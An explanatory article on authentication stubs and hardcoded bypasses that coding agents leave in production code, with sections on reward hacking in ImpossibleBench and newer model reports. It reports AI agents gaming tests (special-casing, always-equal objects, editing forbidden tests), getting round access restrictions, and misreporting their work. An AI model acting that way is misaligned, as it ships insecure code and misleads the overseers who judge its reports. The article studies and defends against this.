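# Test-only authentication bypasses that coding agents leave in production code

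## What are stubbed authentication and hardcoded validation bypasses?

Stubbed authentication is code that replaces a login check and returns a fixed identity, or a fixed "allowed", without checking any credential. A hardcoded validation bypass keeps the check but makes it accept either one particular string written into the source code or every input. Programmers routinely write such code for tests, where it is harmless, but it becomes a security hole when it stays in production code.

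Programmers wrote stubbed authentication and hardcoded validation bypasses before AI programming tools existed, and coding agents now write them too. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats until a task looks finished. People mostly judge its work by whether the tests pass. A login check can easily make a test fail, and a programmer or an agent can remove it in about three lines.

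### One request through an invoice service

Suppose a company runs a small web service that stores its invoices. Every employee may read an invoice, but only an administrator may delete one. The service therefore has to settle two separate matters for each request. Authentication is establishing who is making the request. Authorization is deciding what that caller, once identified, may do. Programmers shorten both words to "auth", which causes enough muddle that MITRE's *CWE-287* advises against the abbreviation and keeps "AuthN" apart from "AuthZ". (MITRE is an American non-profit research organisation, and the Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, is its public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make software insecure.)

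When an employee logs in, a login server gives her browser a JSON Web Token (JWT), which is three pieces of text separated by dots. The first part identifies the signing algorithm. The second holds the claims, which are her user number, her role and the token's expiration time. The third is a digital signature over the other two. Anyone who holds an ordinary JWT can decode and read its claims, but the signature makes changes to them detectable. The login server computes the signature with a private key, and the invoice service checks it with the matching public key. If an employee changes her role from "viewer" to "admin", the signature no longer matches.

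Her browser then sends the token along with every request. Middleware, which is code that runs before the service hands a request to the function responsible for it (the route), does the checking. In Python, with the details trimmed:

```python
def token_is_valid(token):
    try:
        jwt.decode(token, PUBLIC_KEY, algorithms=["RS256"])  # signature, expiry
        return True
    except jwt.InvalidTokenError:
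        return False

def get_current_user(request):
    token = request.headers.get("Authorization", "").removeprefix("Bearer ")
    if not token_is_valid(token):
        raise Unauthorized()                                 # status 401
    claims = jwt.decode(token, options={"verify_signature": False})
    return User(id=claims["sub"], role=claims["role"])

def auth_middleware(request, next_handler):
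    request.user = get_current_user(request)
    return next_handler(request)

def delete_invoice(request, invoice_id):
    if request.user.role != "admin":
        raise Forbidden()                                    # status 403
    database.delete(invoice_id)
    return Response(status=204)
```

A request to delete invoice 42 arrives. The middleware calls `get_current_user`, which takes the token from the request's `Authorization` header and passes it to `token_is_valid`. If the signature is wrong or the token has expired, the client gets status 401 and `delete_invoice` never runs. If the token is valid, `get_current_user` reads its claims, which it can do without verifying the token again, and builds a user from them. The route then checks the user's role and returns status 403 if the user is a viewer. Real services often check slightly more. *CWE-287 Improper Authentication*, from the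 code scanner SiteShadow, also lists the token's issuer and intended audience where they apply.

`delete_invoice` contains no authentication of its own and relies entirely on `request.user`, as would every other route in the service. This is good design. MITRE's *CWE-306* recommends one centralized authentication capability and a clear separation between authentication and authorization, because a route that lacks the check is open to anyone who requests it directly. But a single wrong function upstream then opens all the routes at once. If that function supplies an invented administrator, the role check in `delete_invoice` will work correctly and let the request through.

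### Why tests replace the login

A programmer might want to test that administrators can delete invoices. If the test uses the real login, it needs a running login server, a user account, a signing key and a new token whenever the old one expires. A problem with any of these would make the test fail even if the invoice code worked.

The standard solution is a test double, a stand-in for a real component during a test. *xUnit Test Patterns* (Meszaros, 2007; chapter text on InformIT) lists the usual reasons for using one: the real component is unavailable in the test environment, it will not return the results needed for the test, or running it would have unwanted side effects. Stubs and mocks are both test doubles. A stub returns canned answers, and a mock also checks that the program made the expected calls, though people use the two words loosely in everyday code.

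Some legitimate test doubles approve every request. Abseil's *Test Doubles*, a chapter of Google's book on software engineering, describes a payment service that charges credit cards. To avoid transaction fees on every test run, the chapter replaces the real card service with a class whose charging method consists of the line `return true`. The test can still exercise the logic around the charge, such as the refusal of an expired card.

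For the invoice service, the equivalent looks like this:

```python
def test_admin_can_delete_invoice(monkeypatch):
    monkeypatch.setattr(auth, "get_current_user",
                        lambda request: User(id="1", role="admin"))
    assert client.delete("/invoices/42").status_code == 204
```

The testing tool replaces the function for one test and then restores the real one. The fake administrator is defined in a test file and exists only during the test, so there is nothing wrong with this.

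Most teams also run their tests through continuous integration (CI), an automated build and test run on each proposed change. CI reports only whether those tests passed. If every request in the test suite comes from a genuine administrator, or from a stand-in for one, the suite passes whether the service has a working login check or none at all. Detecting the difference requires a negative test, which passes only if the service refuses a bad request.

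### Four ways to remove the check

The examples below all change the service itself, in the files that the company deploys. They differ mainly in what an attacker must know.

**A mock function that returns an admin user.** This is an authentication stub in its plainest form:

```python
def get_current_user(request):
    # TODO: connect to the real login server
    return User(id="1", role="admin")
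```

The stubbed function ignores its argument and treats every request as an administrator's, whether it comes from an employee or has no token. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know anything to exploit it. Because the stub gives everyone the same identity, a test that a viewer cannot delete an invoice would expose it. DB-GPT, an open-source framework for building AI applications on databases, is a public example of a project with a mock user function.

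**A comparison with a hardcoded token.** Here the real check survives and a private entrance sits in front of it:

```python
def get_current_user(request):
    token = request.headers.get("Authorization", "").removeprefix("Bearer ")
    if token == "test-admin-token":
        return User(id="1", role="admin")
    ...  # the real check follows, unchanged
```

The string an attacker needs is in the repository, so anyone who can read the source has it, including employees with access, former contractors with old copies, and the public if the project is open source. Compiling the program does little to hide the string. MITRE's *CWE-798* shows how a standard Java command prints a hard-coded password from the compiled file. In a very similar example from the same entry, a function called `VerifyAdmin` compares the caller's password with the fixed text "Mew!" and opens a diagnostic mode if they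 match. Every installation of such a product accepts the same password, and an administrator usually cannot change it without patching the program.

A hardcoded signing key is a worse kind of bypass. If the service verifies tokens with a shared secret written into the code, such as `"dev-secret"`, anyone who reads the code can sign a token for any user and any role, and the service's normal verification will accept it.

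**An always-true validator.** The function keeps its name and loses its contents:

```python
def token_is_valid(token):
    # signature check disabled for now
    return True
```

The attacker again needs no secret. `get_current_user` still reads the claims from the token, so the token must have the right shape, but he can write one himself with the role "admin" and any signature. If he has an ordinary account, he can copy the field names from his own token. Employees with genuine tokens notice no change, and a viewer who tries to delete an invoice still gets a 403. The viewer test that exposes the mock user function therefore passes here, and only a request with a forged or expired token reveals the problem.

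**A test-mode flag.** This one leaves both functions alone and steps around them:

```python
def auth_middleware(request, next_handler):
    if request.headers.get("X-Test-Mode") == "1":
        request.user = User(id="1", role="admin")
    else:
        request.user = get_current_user(request)
    return next_handler(request)
```

The attacker must know the header's name and the value it takes. MITRE's *CWE-489* describes the same kind of bypass using a web address instead of a header: a login script accepts an optional parameter called `debug`, and a visitor who adds `debug=1` gets in with an empty username and password. Such names are fairly easy to guess. One of the real cases MITRE lists is a guestbook whose login anyone could skip by setting a parameter named `login_ok` to 1.

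Flags can also be set on the server, as an environment variable or a framework setting. Test Smell Catalog's *Test Hook* has an example in the Ruby on Rails web framework, where the application installs its `require_login` filter unless Rails is running in its test environment. A visitor cannot change that setting from outside, but if someone starts the production server with the wrong value, login is off for everybody, including visitors who know nothing about the bypass.

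A test that sends a forged token is good at finding a validator that always returns true, but it won't find a hardcoded token or a request header that skips authentication, because a service with either of those still rejects forged tokens. To find them, the tester would have to guess the token or the header name, or read the code.

### When a stub becomes a vulnerability

The same expression, `User(id="1", role="admin")`, appears in the harmless test above and in three of the four bypasses. A stub is a vulnerability if it is on the production path, which is the code that a real request to the deployed system can reach, and harmless otherwise.

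CIRCL's *CWE-489* reproduces a related entry from MITRE's companion catalogue of attack patterns. In that pattern, "Exploit Non-Production Interfaces", an adversary uses a sample, demonstration, test or debug interface that someone has unintentionally left enabled on a production system. The interface may have been sensible to build, but it becomes a vulnerability when it is live in production.

Code counts as a bypass regardless of what the programmer intended or who they expected to connect. MITRE says developers commonly add "back door" code for debugging or testing that they don't intend to ship, and it treats this code as a risk because nobody considered it during design or testing. MITRE also describes developers who authenticate callers on one network port, then open a second port without authentication because they assume only the authenticated party will find it. A "temporary" invoice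 route for the test suite relies on the same assumption.

Some cases are less clear-cut. A mock user function in the application's source folder is harmless while nothing calls it, but a single import statement could make it a bypass. A server-side flag is harmless only while it is off, and that setting may be in a different file, or on a different machine, from the code that reads it. Defaults therefore matter a great deal. One of MITRE's listed cases is a workflow product whose default setting allowed all API requests without authentication, and attackers exploited it.

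Whether a stub bypasses authentication in production depends on what calls it, which files go into the build and how the production server is configured, so nobody can tell by reading the stub alone.

### Older names for the problem

Long before coding agents, testers called this "Test Logic in Production", one of the code smells (signs in source code of a deeper design problem) in Meszaros's book. Test Smell Catalog's *Test Logic In Production Code* defines it as production code containing logic that should run only during tests. *Test smells and how to avoid* distinguishes extra machinery that lets a test look inside the program, which may be no worse than untidy, from logic that changes the program's behaviour when it detects a test, such as a login that switches itself off. The catalog calls a condition that chooses between real and test-only logic a "test hook". Enterprise Craftsmanship's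 *Is Equality Comparison a Code Pollution?* uses the term "code pollution" for production code that only the tests need.

In *Quality Code*, Vance (2013) shows a class with an `if (testing)` branch that mocks something up and an `else` branch that runs the real code, and writes that some variation of it exists in most code bases. This is an experienced programmer's impression rather than a count, but it dates from well before AI systems could have written such code.

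The worry in this literature is mostly about the value of the tests. Test Smell Catalog's *Equality Pollution* warns of disaster when a program behaves differently in the test lab and after release. With authentication, there is also a danger that a bypass meant for the test lab can stay active in production.

*Test smells and how to avoid* recommends moving the variable part into a replaceable component. The program installs the real component by default, and the tests substitute one that does nothing. In the invoice service, the middleware would receive its login checker from outside and contain no `if` statement that checks for testing. This is an improvement because the stand-in can then be kept with the test files, but some risk remains. A login checker that does nothing is itself an authentication stub, and if a line of production start-up code installs it by mistake, it has the same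 effect as the mock user function.

Security people file the same code under different headings. Four CWE entries cover most of it:

- **CWE-306, Missing Authentication for Critical Function.** The product performs no authentication for something that requires a provable identity. The mock user function fits here.
- **CWE-287, Improper Authentication.** The product does not prove, or does not sufficiently prove, that a caller's claimed identity is correct. The always-true validator fits this description.
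- **CWE-798, Use of Hard-coded Credentials.** The product contains a fixed password or cryptographic key, and the "inbound" variant checks callers against it. This is the hardcoded token.
- **CWE-489, Active Debug Code.** The release still has debugging code switched on. This is the natural home of the test-mode flag.

These CWE entries fit the bypasses only loosely. CWE-287 is a broad parent class that includes CWE-306, and MITRE discourages using it to classify actual vulnerabilities. It recommends starting with CWE-306 or CWE-1390 (Weak Authentication) instead. MITRE also suggests narrower entries under CWE-798, one for passwords and one for cryptographic keys. CWE-489 is in a separate branch of the catalogue, under poor adherence to coding standards, so two analysts could reasonably classify the same `X-Test-Mode` header differently.

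The classes also describe the vulnerability and mostly leave out how it arose. CWE-306 can cover both a login that a developer forgot to write and one that an agent stubbed out to satisfy a test, and none of the four classes distinguishes a human author from a machine. Counting published vulnerabilities by class will therefore not show how many began as test shortcuts, or how many of those a coding agent wrote.

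## Why do coding agents write a bypass to make a test pass?

A coding agent spends much of a task running tests, reading the failures and editing files, repeating these steps until the tests pass or it runs out of turns. This is usually a reasonable way to write software, but it works badly for login checks because the quickest way to make a failing test pass is often to remove the check.

### Accepting everything passes the tests

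Suppose an agent has written `delete_invoice` and runs a test that expects status 204, the code for a successful deletion. The service returns 401 instead because the test's token has expired. The agent could request a new token from the login server. It could sign a token with a temporary private key and have the service verify it with the matching public key during the test. It could have the test replace `get_current_user` with a stand-in. Or it could edit the service's own code so that `get_current_user` returns an administrator. Each option produces the same output, "1 passed", which the agent reads next.

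Adding more tests doesn't help prevent a bypass if they all expect "accept", because a function that ignores its input and always returns "accept" will pass every one.

The stub can even pass more tests than the real check. If the agent's environment has no working login server, a correct `get_current_user` might fail all 12 tests in a login suite while the stub passes them all, so anyone choosing between them by test results would choose the stub.

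A test that expects a forged token to be rejected would catch this stub. An agent could still pass that test by writing a function that rejects only that token, but that is a much stranger thing to write than `return True`.

### A login is awkward to run in a sandbox

Agents usually run their commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses they can reach. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on its flagship model, describes how a second model reviews certain commands that the company's coding agent, Codex, would run outside the sandbox and blocks those it classifies as unsafe.

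Running an agent in a sandbox is sensible security, but it can remove most of what a real login needs. The login server may be on a network that the sandbox can't reach. The signing keys and passwords are on other machines, and nobody should give them to an agent. A login that sends a code to someone's phone can't finish without the phone. If a test fails for one of these reasons, no legitimate change to the invoice code will fix it.

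How hard it is to run the real check in a sandbox depends on the service's design. The invoice service checks a signature with a public key, which needs no network, and setting up a throwaway key pair for the test might take twenty lines. So running the real check is often awkward but possible. The agent can instead write a one-line stub without finding out how the service loads its keys.

OpenAI measured how its models respond to roughly similar obstacles. Each trial began just after the model had met a restriction, such as an access-denied error, in a simulated workplace. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task, against the spirit of the restriction, in 64% of trials, and its successor Astra did so in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. The study wasn't about failing login tests, but an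 agent that can't reach the login server is in a similar position.

### Three possible reasons

The loop and the sandbox make a bypass easy, but they don't explain why an agent would write one when its instructions ask for a working login.

One possible reason is that developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a score, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. For code, a convenient score is whether the tests pass. If an attempt that stubs out a check gets the top score, training will reinforce that behaviour just as it would a correct solution.

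The agent may also be imitating code it has seen. Models learn from public code, which includes tutorials with fake logins and test files with stubs that approve everything, like the payment example in Google's book. The repository the agent is working on may contain such stubs too.

The bypass may also begin as a legitimate placeholder. A programmer who wants to build an app's invoice pages before its login will often use a fake user, then connect the real login once the pages are finished. An agent may follow the same plan but stop before connecting the login because the tests already pass.

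All three explanations could apply to the same line of code, but they lead to different predictions. If training is responsible, agents should take shortcuts whenever a test blocks them, including in code unrelated to logins. If imitation is responsible, they should write stubs even when no test is failing. If the bypass is scaffolding, the agent should say what it has left unfinished. The training explanation has the most evidence, though nearly all of it concerns test gaming in general rather than authentication.

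### Tests that contradict the specification

It is usually hard to prove that an agent cheated on a test, because a program that passes may be correct. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a set of tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. They took tasks from two established benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (self-contained programming problems) and SWE-bench (repairs to real open-source projects), and altered the tests to contradict the written specification. If a function should return 4 for a certain input, a "one-off" alteration changes the test to require 5. A "conflicting" alteration keeps the test for 4 and adds another that requires 5 for the same input.

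The instructions told the agents to put the specification first and not to change the tests. A program that follows the specification fails the tests, so the share of tasks an agent passes is its cheating rate, which should ideally be zero.

A language model wrote the altered tests, so some were likely to be faulty. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran each altered test on the code with the project's original fix and on the unfixed code, and discarded any test that either version passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off tests and 3.4% of the conflicting ones, leaving 349 tasks of each kind. They couldn't run this check on the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks, which have no standard solutions.

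GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time on the one-off SWE-bench tasks, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the conflicting ones, the rates were 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Opus 4.1 and 49% for OpenAI's o3. Models cheated much less on the LiveCodeBench tasks, where GPT-5's rate on the one-off version was 2.9%. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. Zhong and colleagues had already tuned the prompt to reduce cheating, so careless instructions can't explain these rates.

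These rates don't measure how often agents stub out logins, because the tasks are impossible to pass without cheating. An agent can nearly always fix a failing login test legitimately.

The methods of cheating are more directly relevant. In one task from Django, a Python web framework, the altered test required a single error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 responded with an object that equals every string. In outline:

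```python
class ErrorCode:
    def __eq__(self, other):              # runs when code uses ==
        return isinstance(other, str)     # true for any text at all
```

This is very close to an always-true validator, because a service that compared callers' tokens with such an object would accept any text they sent.

Other agents used special-casing, in which the program checks for the exact input from the test and returns the output needed to pass. The check for the hardcoded `"test-admin-token"` works the same way. Sonnet 3.7 went further in one task, writing code that recognised the settings from a particular test, counted its own calls and returned a different database name on the second call.

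The remaining method was to edit the tests, which the instructions forbade. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did this in over 79% of their cheats on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time. The difference matters for security because editing a test leaves the service unchanged, while the other methods put the cheat in the program that a company ships.

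Some of the test edits are also less serious than the word "cheating" suggests. In one example, Sonnet 3.7 reversed an assertion that the researchers had made incorrect and explained in a comment why Python behaves the other way. It disobeyed an explicit instruction, but a human colleague might have made the same correction.

### What reduced the cheating

Zhong and colleagues then varied the conditions. The table gives cheating rates on the conflicting tasks before and after two of the changes.

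| Change | Tasks | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt in place of a loose one | LiveCodeBench | 92% → 1% | over 85% → 33% | – |
| Strict prompt in place of a loose one | SWE-bench | 66% → 54% | – | 55% → 50% |
| Permission to stop | SWE-bench | 54% → 9% | 49% → 12% | much smaller effect |

The loosest prompt included instructions to follow the specification, pass all the tests and not modify them. When the instruction to pass the tests was removed, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, as one would expect if training had rewarded passing. This doesn't prove that it had, because the agents received a report of the failed tests after each submission and could reasonably have inferred that they were meant to pass them. The strictest prompt included instructions to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to shape the code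 around it. It nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the self-contained problems but reduced it far less on the large repositories, where most professional programming happens.

Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, which helped most with Opus 4.1. Special-casing and the always-equal object still worked. Read-only tests would also do little to prevent an authentication stub, because the agent writes it in the service and doesn't need to edit the tests.

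Agents also cheated more when they could submit several times with feedback. Averaged over the models, the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks rose from 33% to 38%, while the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%. Failure reports help an agent fix real mistakes, but after enough of them, a cheat may be the only thing it hasn't tried.

The most informative evidence about the cause comes from giving agents permission to stop. In the standard set-up, the strict prompt told agents to stop at a flawed test but gave them no way to do so. The run continued for a fixed number of turns, and every failed submission returned more failures. The researchers then let agents submit a set phrase that asked for human intervention and ended the run at once. GPT-5's cheating fell by five-sixths and o3's by about three-quarters. The models and their training were unchanged, so most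 of this cheating must have depended on having no acceptable way to fail. If training did give these models a habit of passing tests by any means, a simple way to stop was often enough to override it.

When an agent can't reach the login server, the correct result is often a report that it could not test the login. If its loop ends only when the tests pass, the agent can't finish with that report, so it may write a bypass instead.

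Opus 4.1 hardly responded to the exit, so the OpenAI result doesn't apply to every model. It isn't clear why Opus 4.1 differed. Perhaps an agent that repairs a wrong test has no reason to use the exit.

Zhong and colleagues also found that agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. That counts against the idea that agents cheat as a last resort when a problem is beyond them. The researchers suggest that even cheating on a difficult repair requires some understanding of the code. Writing a login stub requires very little understanding. Agents with more tools also cheated more on SWE-bench. The researchers suspect that models received most of their later training with tools, which would fit the training explanation, but they didn't test this.

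### Test gaming in the models of 2026

The developers have since released several newer generations of models, and test gaming has continued. Anthropic also tests its Claude models on coding problems with no honest solution. According to All Things How, a technology site, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both tried to cheat on 45% of them. Adding an instruction not to cheat lowered the rate to 37.5% for Opus 4.6 and 12.5% for Opus 4.7. *Reward Hacking*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives 37.5% without the instruction and 20.0% with it. These figures are second-hand, and all are multiples of 2.5 points, so the number of trials may have been fairly small. If they are right, Opus 4.7 is much better than Opus 4.6 at obeying an instruction not to cheat, but no less likely to try cheating without one.

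Less evidence is available for the most recent model. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that Anthropic broadened its alignment testing to include impossible tasks and that the model has the best score so far on the company's automated behavioural audit. The audit covers thousands of simulated scenarios of many kinds, so the score doesn't show how often the model special-cases tests.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half the time. It counts as cheating any attempt that exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with its standard agent software (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source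 code that contained the expected answer.

METR's usual method, which counts cheats as failures, gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the cheats as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but the finding is unflattering to OpenAI, so there is little reason to think the approval inflated it.

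A team that judges an agent only by whether tests pass counts every cheat as a success, as METR did in its 270-hour calculation. But METR's tasks cover software in general, so its figures don't show how many of the agent's cheats would involve a login.

OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra describes less flagged misbehaviour than with Sol. The company took 54,218 past internal coding tasks, had both models produce a new final turn for each, and used an automated monitor to label misbehaviour. Flags of low or moderate severity fell from 19.46% of tasks with Sol to 13.62% with Astra. Reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, was one of the categories that fell. OpenAI says that its training penalises cheating when it arises, so the drop roughly fits the training explanation. But the company also changed its pre-training data and its grading,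 and any of these changes might be responsible. The monitor also judged misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. The monitor may therefore have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, which would account for some of the drop.

In one flagged case related to logins, a user asked Astra to add fake users to a staging workspace (a copy of the system used for testing). The normal route for adding members rejected the request, so Astra used an administrative connection to create the memberships directly in the database. The description doesn't mention a failing test. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to overeagerness to finish the task, combined with a habit of assuming that anything not explicitly forbidden is allowed. Training could also produce this tendency, which is broader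 than gaming a test score and would just as easily lead an agent to bypass a login check.

### Stubs copied from other code

There is less direct evidence that agents write bypasses by imitating public code. The results from the impossible tasks suggest that imitation isn't a complete explanation, because changing the prompt cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% without changing what it had learned from public code. Few tutorials also teach how to write an object that equals every string.

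Fake logins are common in example code, so imitation could matter more for them than for the unusual tricks that agents use on impossible tasks. A fairly simple experiment could separate imitation from pressure to pass the test. Researchers would give agents the same login task with and without a failing test, in repositories with and without an existing fake login, and count the new fake logins in each group. If agents added them as often without the failing test, pressure to pass could not be the main cause.

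According to a Newsroom America headline, 94% of coding agents broke the rules after seeing a colleague's accepted shortcut, compared with 4% of agents that saw only legitimate work. An effect that large would make even one leftover stub in a repository a serious problem. But the headline comes from an automated newsroom and omits what the task was and what counted as breaking the rules, so the figures need confirmation before anyone relies on them.

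### Stubs left for later

The most charitable explanation is that the agent writes the bypass as scaffolding, to be replaced later, and this is surely right some of the time. Programmers write comments like `# TODO: connect to the real login server` when they plan to return to the code. But an agent's task may end as soon as the tests pass, and then nobody returns to the code unless a person reads the comment or gives the agent another task.

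If the agent meant the stub as a temporary placeholder, it should say so in its closing message, but models don't do this reliably. OpenAI ran coding tasks chosen to tempt models into misreporting their work, for example by claiming to have run a check that they never ran. Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In a simpler evaluation, the task normally called for a search tool, but the tool was unavailable, much as a login server is unavailable in a sandbox. Sol failed to disclose this in its final message ten times as often as Astra. Both ratios come from artificial tests, so they don't show how often either model misleads people in ordinary use. *Reward Hacking* also lists cases in which models put placeholder data into what looked like production systems, and made unjustified assumptions without telling the user.

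An agent's explanation in the code doesn't reliably show why it wrote a bypass. One of the impossible tasks called for a fix that gave a new setting name priority over an outdated one, but the altered test required the outdated one to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and justified it as "backward compatibility". A second model checking for cheating accepted this justification. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether Opus invented the justification or had misunderstood the task. Their monitors caught 86–89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where the tasks involve more code and false explanations are harder to spot. A comment that calls a login stub "temporary" is similarly weak evidence of a plan to replace it.

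## How does a test shortcut end up in the code that ships?

A bypass on a programmer's laptop has to get through several steps before it can harm anyone. The agent or programmer saves the edits to the repository as a commit. CI runs the tests, a colleague may read the diff, and someone merges the commit into the main version of the code. A build then packages the application's files, and a server starts the package with the server's own settings.

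Most of these steps do little to stop an authentication stub. The tests pass, sometimes because of the stub. The build copies whatever is in the application's folder, and a service that treats every caller as an administrator starts up and answers requests normally. Unless the team has added a check for such stubs, the reviewer has to catch them.

### A fake user in the wrong file

In the simplest case, an agent writes the fake administrator into `auth.py`, the module the real service uses, instead of into the test. A build normally includes `auth.py` and leaves out the test files, so the fake administrator ships with the next release.

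Some projects make the safe edit easier to find. In Jobmon's *Source code for server.web.routes.utils*, a shared `get_user` function reads the user from the session, and a comment explains that it is a separate method so that tests can mock it. An agent that reads the comment can mock the function in the test instead of editing it.

### A fake as the default

A replaceable login checker, as *Test smells and how to avoid* recommends, normally has the real check as its default. The trouble starts when somebody reverses this:

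```python
def create_app(check_login=fake_admin):      # was: get_current_user
```

Any code that calls `create_app()` without an argument now gets a service with no login. This is convenient for the tests, but a production start-up file that makes the same call also starts the service without a login. If the argument had no default, Python would raise an error whenever a call omitted it, and the service wouldn't start.

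Software that people buy or copy as a starting point can come with a mocked user by default. Minimals' *Get user info*, a help page for a user-interface template, says the project uses one during development and shows how to switch to the real user. A mocked user in the interface doesn't by itself give access to the server, which should check every request anyway, but it stays in the code until the developer replaces it.

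### Settings that nobody set

A test-mode flag can be on in production even though nobody turned it on. This line looks as if it keeps the login on by default:

```python
SKIP_LOGIN = bool(os.environ.get("SKIP_LOGIN", "false"))
```

Environment variables are text, and Python's `bool` treats any non-empty text as true, including the word "false". If the code passes `SKIP_LOGIN` to `bool` with "false" as the default, the service skips login on any server where nobody has set the variable, and setting it to "false" does not turn the bypass off. If the service instead checks logins only when `AUTH_ENABLED` equals "true", a new server without that setting accepts everyone.

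Sometimes software ships with authentication turned off. The start-up script for FastGPT, a platform for building AI agents, launched the browser-based code editor code-server with the option `--auth none`. According to Vulners' entry on the vulnerability, *CVE-2026-42302*, this let people without a login run code on versions from 4.14.10 until the fix in 4.14.13. The security newsletter AuthorityGate (2026) reports that PraisonAI, an agent framework, also shipped with authentication off.

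Secrets have the same weakness. A programmer who wants the service to start on a new laptop without any configuration might write:

```python
SIGNING_SECRET = os.environ.get("SIGNING_SECRET", "dev-secret")
```

If the variable isn't set on the production server, the service uses the hardcoded key. Every genuine login still works, so users have no reason to complain.

LightRAG, an open-source tool for answering questions from a collection of documents, had a fallback of this kind. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-61740* describes an operator who protects the service with an API key, a password for programs, but doesn't set up user accounts. LightRAG then signs tokens with a default secret from its public source code and only logs a warning. It also gives a guest token to anyone who requests one, and the function that protects the routes accepts a valid guest token before it checks the API key. A stranger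 can therefore forge or request a token and get in without the API key the operator was relying on. A service that won't start without a secret would not have this problem.

### Test code inside the application

Production code can also import a fixture, which is an object or piece of data that several tests share. An agent looking for something that returns a user may find `fake_admin` in the test folder and import it into the service. If the build leaves that folder out, the service crashes safely at start-up. The agent may then fix the crash by moving `fake_admin` into the application's folder.

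Some packages keep mocks beside the real components. One Go package on pkg.go.dev, the public index for the Go programming language, has both `NewJwtAuth`, which creates a real token checker, and `NewMockAuth`, which creates a mock of the same interface. The listing includes no vulnerability report. Exporting a mock lets other packages use it in their tests, but production code can import it just as easily.

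The damage from a mistaken import depends on the mock. Skia, Google's graphics project, has an automatically generated authentication mock that stops the program if it is called without a configured return value. Importing this mock by mistake would probably cause an error on the first request. A handwritten fake that always returns an administrator would let that request through.

### Four commits to an open invoice service

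A series of small changes can remove a login check even when each change looks reasonable. Suppose the invoice service starts from `main.py`, which creates the application and passes it to the web server.

In the first commit, an agent makes the login checker replaceable so that it can test invoice deletion:

```python
# app.py
def create_app(check_login=get_current_user):
    def auth_middleware(request, next_handler):
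        request.user = check_login(request)
        return next_handler(request)
    return App(middleware=[auth_middleware], routes=ROUTES)

# main.py
app = create_app()
```

The tests pass in a `fake_admin` from the test folder, and production uses the real check. This is a good design.

Later, an agent writes eight tests for monthly reports. They call `create_app()` without an argument, so they all fail with status 401. The agent could add the fake to each test, but it makes the fake the default instead and moves it into the application's folder. It also remembers production:

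```python
# app.py
def create_app(check_login=fake_admin):

# main.py
app = create_app(check_login=get_current_user)
```

The third commit prepares a move to a new hosting company, whose instructions ask for a start-up file named `wsgi.py`. The agent looks at how the rest of the repository creates the application. Most examples are in the tests, and it copies them:

```python
# wsgi.py
app = create_app()
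```

Nothing runs this file yet. In the fourth commit, a colleague changes the server's start command from `main:app` to `wsgi:app`.

| After commit | Tests | Production |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replaceable checker | 12 of 12 pass | Real login |
| 2. Fake as the default | 20 of 20 pass | Real login, because `main.py` asks for it |
| 3. New start-up file | 20 of 20 pass | Real login, because the server still runs `main.py` |
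| 4. New start command | 20 of 20 pass | No login: a request without a token can delete invoice 42 |

The fourth commit exposes the service by changing one word in a configuration file, and its diff doesn't mention users or logins. The second commit added the fake authentication code, which was harmless in production at the time. Deciding which commit introduced the vulnerability would be hard, and harder still if agents had written some of the commits and people the others.

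A negative test would help only if it tested the application that runs in production. A test that calls `create_app()` and sends a request without a token would fail at the second commit. But a careful programmer might write `create_app(check_login=get_current_user)` to be sure of testing the real check, and that test would pass after all four commits. To find the open service, the test has to load the application from `wsgi.py`, as the production server does.

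### DB-GPT's mock user function

In DB-GPT versions through 0.8.2, a real service depends on a fake user. This flaw, CVE-2026-77932, is rated critical. GCVE's *Missing Authentication for Critical Function*, a database page of vulnerabilities of this class, includes the advisory, dated 20 October 2026.

The vulnerable endpoint, `/api/v1/chat/react-agent`, passes a prompt to a ReAct agent, a language model that alternates between reasoning and using tools. Two of the tools run Python code and shell commands. Before the agent starts, the service calls `get_user_from_headers` to identify the sender. HOL's *CVE-2026-80104* (2026), an article on a related flaw, describes this function as a mock that returns the role "admin" whether or not the request contains a `user_id` header.

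The service therefore accepts an outside attacker as an administrator, and the attacker can send a prompt that makes the agent run a command. The tool doesn't sandbox the command and runs it as root, the account with full control of a system. This gives the attacker control of the container, the packaged environment in which the web server runs. From there the attacker can also reach the bundled database, which has default credentials.

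A real login would have kept strangers from using the tools, but any user with access to the agent could still have run commands as root. The missing sandbox was a separate, serious flaw, and the mock exposed it to everyone who could reach the server.

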